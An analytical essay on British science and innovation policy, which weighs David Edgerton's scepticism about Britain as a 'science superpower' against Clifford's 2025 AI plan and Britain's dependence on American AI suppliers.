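Citations are the only measure on which Britain looks like a great power. It had 2.5 per cent of the world's research spending but contributed to 13.4 per cent of the most cited papers. The measure favours countries that collaborate a lot, because it must count a paper by British and American authors once for each country. The shares in that column add up to more than 100 per cent even with most of the world left out. Britain still does far better than Japan or South Korea, which spend more. But being good at academic science is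 not the same as having the industries, since Japan has three times Britain's share of the industries and less than a quarter of its share of the papers.

### The case for ambition

Research can still be a good use of money. In *Innovation for Growth Summit* (2025), UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes about £10 billion of public research funding a year, describes the research system as Britain's "biggest, perhaps only, differentiating asset" among major economies. UKRI has an interest in saying so, because its job is to fund research. But Jones, who dismisses the superpower talk, also sees benefits in strong universities. Their reputation attracts foreign students, who brought in £17.6 billion in 2019. The students' fees subsidised research, and some stayed to work.

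A better defence of research starts from Edgerton's own view that most techniques come from abroad. Kieron Flanagan, Andrew James and Edmond Smith make it in *Can the UK be a 'Science and Technology Superpower'?*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. They think British policy rests on the mistaken belief that a discovery and its commercial use normally happen in the same country. Every country is small compared with the rest of the world, so somebody elsewhere will usually commercialise its discoveries, yet many countries believe that they alone are good at discovery and bad at selling the results. Flanagan, James and Smith therefore treat "absorptive capacity", the ability to use other countries' discoveries, as the real return on British research.

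This justifies a lot of spending on research, but ministers would judge the results more by how quickly British firms and hospitals took up good ideas, and less by where the ideas came from. It also gives no reason to favour fields in which Britain hopes to be first.

David Willetts, science minister from 2010 to 2014, wanted to favour particular fields. He argued that the state should help promising technologies move from the laboratory to the market, and in 2013 he named eight, including advanced materials, space and synthetic biology. The think tank Onward has also argued for combining high ambition with selective support. The "large Canada" figures do not settle the matter on their own, because a country with under 3 per cent of the world's research can still be very good at a few things.

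It does depend on the state choosing well and then sticking to its choices. In Edgerton's post-war examples, above all Concorde, governments stuck to bad choices for too long. Jones gives a more recent example of the opposite problem. In 2017 the government tied a large research fund to its new industrial strategy, then scrapped the strategy in 2021, although the same party was still in power. Jones favours choosing, and suggests floating offshore wind and nuclear fusion as fields where Britain has some advantage. He thinks Britain can probably no longer catch up in making silicon chips.

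Life sciences are the best evidence for the optimists. British-owned drug companies do 7.5 per cent of the world's pharmaceutical research, about three times what one would expect for Britain's size. Leal-Ayala and colleagues also found that holders of research council grants named AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline as partners most often. Here British science and British industry do seem to strengthen each other. The researchers can't say which came first. Good universities may have produced the drug companies, or the drug companies may have kept the universities' biology departments strong. The success is also narrow, because those two companies account for 44 per cent of research spending by the 63 British-owned firms on the list.

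Outside such industries much of the value seems to go abroad. The Cambridge study contains no single figure for how much Britain keeps, but it has several clues:

- Since 2012, 80 per cent of the university spinouts that sold shares to the public have done so on foreign stock exchanges.
- Between 2012 and 2021 British firms bought only about a third of the spinouts that found a buyer.
- Foreign-owned companies carried out 48 per cent of business research in Britain in 2023.

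These figures can mean different things. A foreign buyer may close a British laboratory or bring it the money and customers it needed. Foreign firms that do research in Britain also employ British scientists. In Britain 5.9 per cent of start-ups emigrate, compared with 6 per cent in Europe as a whole, so the loss of inventions that Burnham complains about is hardly peculiar to Britain. Spinouts may also be the wrong thing to worry about, since, according to the study, Britain's most valuable start-ups mostly come from people with careers in business rather than from universities.

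### The everyday economy

Edgerton offered an alternative while Labour was still in opposition, in *Why the Everyday Economy is the Innovation Labour Needs*, an essay for the Political Quarterly. He proposed that Labour build its economic policy around the everyday economy, the essential goods and services that people use daily. These include transport, telephones, food, education, personal care and sewers, whether the state or a private firm provides them. The everyday economy is much larger than the part of the economy that competes with foreign producers.

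In July 2022 Keir Starmer, then Labour's leader, promised that his industrial strategy would include a plan for the everyday economy. In the same speech he called for more research, more start-ups and more commercial use of universities. Edgerton thinks Labour had to choose between the two, because the everyday economy is "an alternative, not a supplement". Britain had been trying spinouts and academic research since the 1990s, and growth had been historically low. He says the low growth was to be expected, since Britain produces no more than about 2 per cent of the world's innovation.

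Under his plan, Britain would get most of its new technology, such as better batteries and wind turbines, by imitating other countries. It would focus its own inventive effort on areas where no other country has such a lead, above all on maintaining and improving everyday services. Many of these services need a lot of equipment, so much of the money would presumably go on things like pipes, vehicles and networks. This part of the economy suffers from low pay and low productivity, and a new battery factory would do little to help its workers, such as those in care.

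Edgerton wants political, social and cultural innovation as well as technical innovation, and he counts better everyday services as part of it. A new way of organising home care, for example, would change how people work and live, as a new machine can. He also says explicitly that the aim should be transformation, not growth for its own sake, so GDP alone would be a poor measure of his policy's success.

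Edgerton's focus on the everyday economy faces two serious difficulties. Some everyday work is hard to speed up without making it worse. A carer who visits twice as many people in a day is more productive on paper, but those people may get less care. Britain also has to pay for its imports, including the batteries and turbines that Edgerton wants it to adopt. Jones argues for more high-value exports partly for this reason, and Britain can't export bus services or sewers. Edgerton could reply that reliable transport and healthy workers help exporters too, but then the everyday economy starts to look more like a supplement to industrial policy than an alternative to it.

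The present government has moved only slightly towards Edgerton's position. The briefing paper for Burnham's October summit named better diffusion, the spread of existing techniques, as one of five changes that Britain needs, according to Research Agenda. Burnham himself promised £1 billion over four years for clusters that might become "truly world-leading". The food industry shows how far state support for research still is from Edgerton's priorities. Food and drink is Britain's largest manufacturing industry, and for its size it does about two and a half times as much research as the OECD average. In 2022 it got 0.1 per cent of the British government's funding for business research, compared with an OECD average of 5 per cent. Food companies may not need a subsidy when they already do so much research, but the same could be said of drug companies, which got 4.5 per cent.

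## British claims to lead in AI, 2017 to 2026

British ministers now promise to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) more often than in any other field. Edgerton was sceptical early on. On 19 December 2017 he gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI, together with Peter McOwan, who worked on social robots, and the statistician David Spiegelhalter. The transcript is in UK Parliament's *Dyson, Fujitsu and Ocado*, a volume of the inquiry's oral evidence.

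The chairman first asked which stories about AI were dominant. Edgerton picked the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that the World Economic Forum had recently made popular, and pointed out that it was almost seventy years old. In 1948 the American sociologist Harry Elmer Barnes announced that atomic energy and supersonic transport were about to bring a fourth industrial revolution. In the 1960s he instead dated the fourth revolution to 1935 and decided that a fifth was under way. Britain lost a great deal of money on both technologies, with the gas-cooled reactor and Concorde. Edgerton told the peers that Britain would have been better off without either project.

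Edgerton then read out a passage spoken by Harold Wilson in 1963, without at first naming him. Wilson said that computers already had powers of memory and judgement far beyond any human being's. He said office work was changing faster than engineering, because wage sheets were easier to program than an engineering job. Machine tools could make new machine tools without human help, he said, and unless people took control, "the machines are going to assert their control over man". Edgerton said one should assume that most such talk was "just reheated nonsense from a hundred years ago" unless there was evidence to the contrary.

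This is a good reason to distrust the rhetoric, but it can't show what AI will do. If people make the same claim about every new machine, they will also make it about any machine that lives up to it, and Edgerton allows for that possibility with the word "unless".

Baroness Grender, a committee member, thought Parliament had to make sure the next generation was ready to embrace change. Edgerton disagreed quite strongly. He thought Parliament should give people choices instead of educating them for a future that experts had already decided on. People invent far more techniques than they can use, so they have to reject most of them, and he said the public had a right and even a duty to do so. When Baroness Bakewell said that driverless cars would put taxi and lorry drivers out of work, he replied "If we have them", and mentioned buses, trains, walking and cycling. He blamed the hype on supposed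 experts rather than the press, and said they talked about AI "in this extremely crude, ahistorical, unanalytical evidence-free way".

Edgerton said Britain might be able to use AI "without being an innovator in that area". He had long made the same argument about looms and motor cars. He had once looked into the claim that Britain was uniquely strong in the biosciences and found five or six rich countries at roughly the same level. He guessed that AI was similar but said he didn't know. When Lord Hollick asked what strengths Britain did have in AI, Edgerton said, "I could not answer that question."

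Edgerton offered the committee a general pattern but no evidence about British AI. His guess was at best half right. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI, so there is no group of five or six equals.

The committee's report of April 2018, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, was more hopeful. It concluded that Britain was in a strong position to be among the world leaders in AI. The committee accepted that Britain could not match American or Chinese investment and named Germany and Canada as closer comparisons, which is similar to Edgerton's "large Canada". But it thought Britain could lead the world in the ethics of AI. Edgerton had warned the peers that people sometimes discuss ethics to avoid discussing economics and politics.

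### The plan of January 2025

Seven years later Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) for Peter Kyle, Labour's science secretary. The government accepted all fifty recommendations. Edgerton is not known to have discussed the plan, so any comparison with his argument is an inference from his other work.

Kyle's foreword follows a pattern that Edgerton had been describing for thirty years. Kyle recalls British discoveries from Alan Turing's work on computing to Tim Berners-Lee's World Wide Web, then warns that Britain "risks falling behind" the United States and China. The pride and the fear come from the same techno-nationalist assumption. Kyle also says, at the start of the foreword, that Britain is the third largest AI market in the world, and on Edgerton's view this fact about use would be more encouraging than the discoveries.

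Clifford divided the plan into three parts: foundations such as data centres and skills, then adoption, then "homegrown AI". The part on adoption is close to a policy based on Edgerton's argument. Officials would look for useful AI products, try them on a small scale and spread the ones that worked. Clifford's example is a £21 million fund that helped 66 English hospital trusts buy AI tools for reading scans. He also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that great powers rise by spreading new technologies through their economies more than by inventing them first.

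In the third part Clifford sets a different aim, writing that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". He says it must have national champions at the frontier, meaning British companies whose AI is among the most capable in the world. He recommends a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to invest in promising firms and offer them data, computing power and help with recruiting. The unit later got a £500 million fund.

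Clifford's models for this were Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s. They are odd models for an AI maker, because both countries excelled as takers. Japan grew very fast in the 1960s mainly by using techniques that other countries had used first, and Singapore's board made its name by attracting foreign manufacturers. Japanese firms did later become makers, but that took decades, and Clifford wanted champions by 2030.

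The money is also small for such an ambition. Clifford recommended that the government expand its AI Research Resource, a set of public computers for researchers, at least twentyfold by 2030. He also noted that developers trained the leading models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019, and he expected similar growth by 2029. If both happened, the public computers would fall about 500 times further behind the frontier. Clifford acknowledged that Britain had to "run to stand still" and that publicly controlled computing would be the smallest part of its supply.

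Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, describes the largest result so far, a supercomputer near Bristol called Isambard-AI. It cost the government £225 million and ranks fifteenth in the world, a respectable position for a machine that fits into half a tennis court. But Clifford has put a single year's global spending on AI infrastructure at $500 billion, more than 1,600 times the cost of Isambard-AI. Edgerton complained that ministers oversold a tiny bet on the graphene centre, and his complaint applies to the national champions as well.

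The evidence for the benefits of adoption is uneven. Clifford writes that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, about a seventh of Britain's GDP. He took the number from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in Britain. His claim that AI assistants can free up to a fifth of an employee's time rests on interviews with business leaders. He has better evidence for some uses, such as a pilot with teachers in which an AI marking tool was 92 per cent accurate on the literacy work of eight- and nine-year-olds.

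Clifford called the part on adoption "Change lives by embracing AI", and Edgerton would probably disagree with him here. Edgerton cares about use, but he doesn't favour adopting everything. A hospital that tries an AI tool and rejects it has also made a technical choice, and in his view such choices are most of what a society does with inventions. Clifford's pilots would allow a hospital to do this, but he asks regulators to report every year only on how they have enabled AI-driven innovation, and doesn't require anyone to report what they sensibly rejected.

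Clifford has since put more weight on adoption. Highfield reports in *How Britain can harness the AI revolution* that Clifford told a public discussion in Bradford that governments "get fixated on research and building the tech", and proposed "muscular adoption" instead. He argued that a country that uses AI ambitiously, for example to help run hospitals, would work closely with the developers and could influence the technology more than it could through frontier research alone. He also said that British firms were "pretty bad at adopting technology". If he is right, the question is why some countries are better than others at using technology that everyone can buy, which Edgerton's account of post-war Britain does not explain.

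### Edgerton's predictions nine years on

In 2017 Edgerton made two predictions that can now be partly checked. He said that each new technique has a small effect relative to the whole economy, and that leaving the European Union would probably matter much more than AI for children's job prospects. In a 2026 interview with Bell in *Generative Futures*, he remained as sceptical, calling AI "very largely hype" and saying it had not yet had a major impact. He said company bosses who compare it to fire, electricity or the Manhattan Project are doing public relations for investors and governments. He suggested nuclear power as a better comparison, since its promoters had promised electricity "too cheap to meter".

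"Hype" is a poor description of what AI can now do. At the Bradford discussion Clifford said that AI had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person two hours, and that this length was doubling every seven months. By December 2026 AI agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, two American companies released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computers of Wilson's time could do none of this. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

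Edgerton's prediction about the economy has held up better. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026. Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures that *Fortune* reported in December, while American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend, so building for AI may have created more jobs than companies said they cut because of it.

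The effects are easier to see in particular occupations. The data firm Revelio Labs found in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide had fallen 5.3 per cent from its peak in December 2023, which followed more than a decade of growth. Counts of layoffs also exclude people firms never hired, and American figures are only a rough guide to Britain. The comparison with Brexit is even harder to judge, because a child who was twelve in 2017 is only now starting work.

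Some of Edgerton's opponents also expected low unemployment in 2026, so it doesn't show that he was right and they were wrong. Richard Susskind, who has studied AI and the professions, gave evidence to the same committee a month earlier. In the UK Parliament transcript he predicts that the 2020s will bring "redeployment rather than unemployment", with the great loss of work coming in the 2030s and 2040s. Viscount Ridley raised an objection like Edgerton's, that people had issued bloodcurdling warnings about automation ever since the threshing machine, and employment had gone up. Susskind replied that new jobs would appear as before, but that this time machines would take those too. Listing old predictions that failed doesn't answer his argument, since no earlier machine could learn such a wide range of work.

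Edgerton's rule about single techniques has the same problem. It works well for a loom or a space rocket, which each do one kind of job, but one AI system can write software, summarise case law and help with research that may produce other new techniques. Bell raised a version of this point with Edgerton, borrowing the historian Adam Tooze's description of AI as a "technology of technology". Edgerton answered that processing information had been central to life for centuries, and that every new technique is by definition new, so none has an exact parallel in the past.

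That is sensible, but it weakens his own use of Wilson's speech. If the steam engine is a poor guide to AI, so are the failed forecasts of 1963. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that people who are uncertain about the present turn to history and usually come away comforted. His examples include fascism and the nuclear arms race, both of which the world survived. Edgerton is a far more careful historian than the executives he makes fun of, but "we have been here before" is also a comforting conclusion.

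### Dependence on American firms

Edgerton's case for using foreign techniques depends on foreigners continuing to supply them. A mill owned the foreign loom it bought, but a British bank that uses American AI usually rents it over the internet from one of a handful of companies, and the supplier can raise the price or cut the bank off. Governments can also interfere. Olson reports that in June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two advanced models made by the American company Anthropic.

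In another of Bell's interviews, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey said that western Europe could easily get American technology after the Second World War, largely because the US government wanted a strong Europe as a buffer against the Soviet Union. He is less sure that Europe will have the same access to American AI. This matters for Edgerton's argument because much of his evidence that countries grow rich on other people's inventions comes from those postwar decades, when American technology was unusually easy to get.

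Edgerton's argument allows an exception for security, as with Germany's production of petrol from coal. But if hospitals, banks and ministries all come to rely on AI, that exception could cover a large part of the economy. He would also care who owns AI. He told the Lords that people should decide together who controls new techniques, and he complained that governments lacked the will to control private corporations in the public interest.

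Britain can't necessarily escape by building its own. Hamish Low, an AI policy researcher whom Bell also interviewed, says a British AI chip company would still need a Taiwanese factory to make its chips and South Korean memory to go with them, and American export rules could cut it off from both. Low wants Britain to develop something the United States needs, as it needs the Dutch company ASML, which has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. Washington would then have a reason to keep Britain supplied. He admits that this is incredibly difficult, since every other country is looking for its own ASML.

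Downloading a model is a cheaper form of protection. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can keep running the model whatever the developer or its government decides. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best such model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American model with published weights was about six months behind. A bank that lost its American supplier could therefore carry on with a slightly less advanced model, if Britain had enough computers to run it and the bank was willing to trust it. This is a good argument for machines like Isambard-AI, and it doesn't depend on any British company reaching the frontier.

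Olson describes Britain's present strategy in much the same way. France is trying to build Mistral into a rival to OpenAI, while Britain wants AI that could serve banks and oil companies adequately if they lost access to an American model. Such a backup is much easier to reconcile with Edgerton's argument than the national champions of 2025. It is unclear whether ministers have given up on being first. Andy Burnham abolished the department that had commissioned Clifford's plan, but his goal of making Britain "the world's leading innovation nation" is hardly more modest.

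The best evidence that Britain can lead in AI is DeepMind, which three researchers founded in London in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Kyle lists it among Britain's pioneering firms. Clifford calls it a "local" winner, and its research does happen in London. Tom Forth, a data specialist on Highfield's panel, said that Google's Gemini, one of the strongest AI models in the world, was largely British technology and that people should be very proud of it. DeepMind also counts against Edgerton's 2017 guess, because few other rich countries had anything like it. At the hearing where Edgerton made that guess, McOwan joked that DeepMind had used a very large pay cheque to kidnap the colleague who replaced him. He thought such companies threatened the universities, which could no longer recruit lecturers, but were also a useful source of knowledge.

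But Google decides what DeepMind works on and keeps the profits. Britain gets the salaries, the taxes and experienced people who may start their own companies. Otherwise it benefits much as other countries do. Clifford credits AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, with saving the equivalent of 400 million years of researchers' time. DeepMind put the predictions online for scientists everywhere, so most of that saving went to researchers outside Britain.

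If DeepMind had stayed under British ownership, it might still not have built a model like Gemini. Training such a model takes an enormous amount of money and computing power, which Google had and British investors probably would not have provided. The sale to Google matters most if access to these models becomes a political question. Google is an American company, so if the US government barred foreigners from using Gemini, DeepMind's presence in London would probably do little to protect British users.
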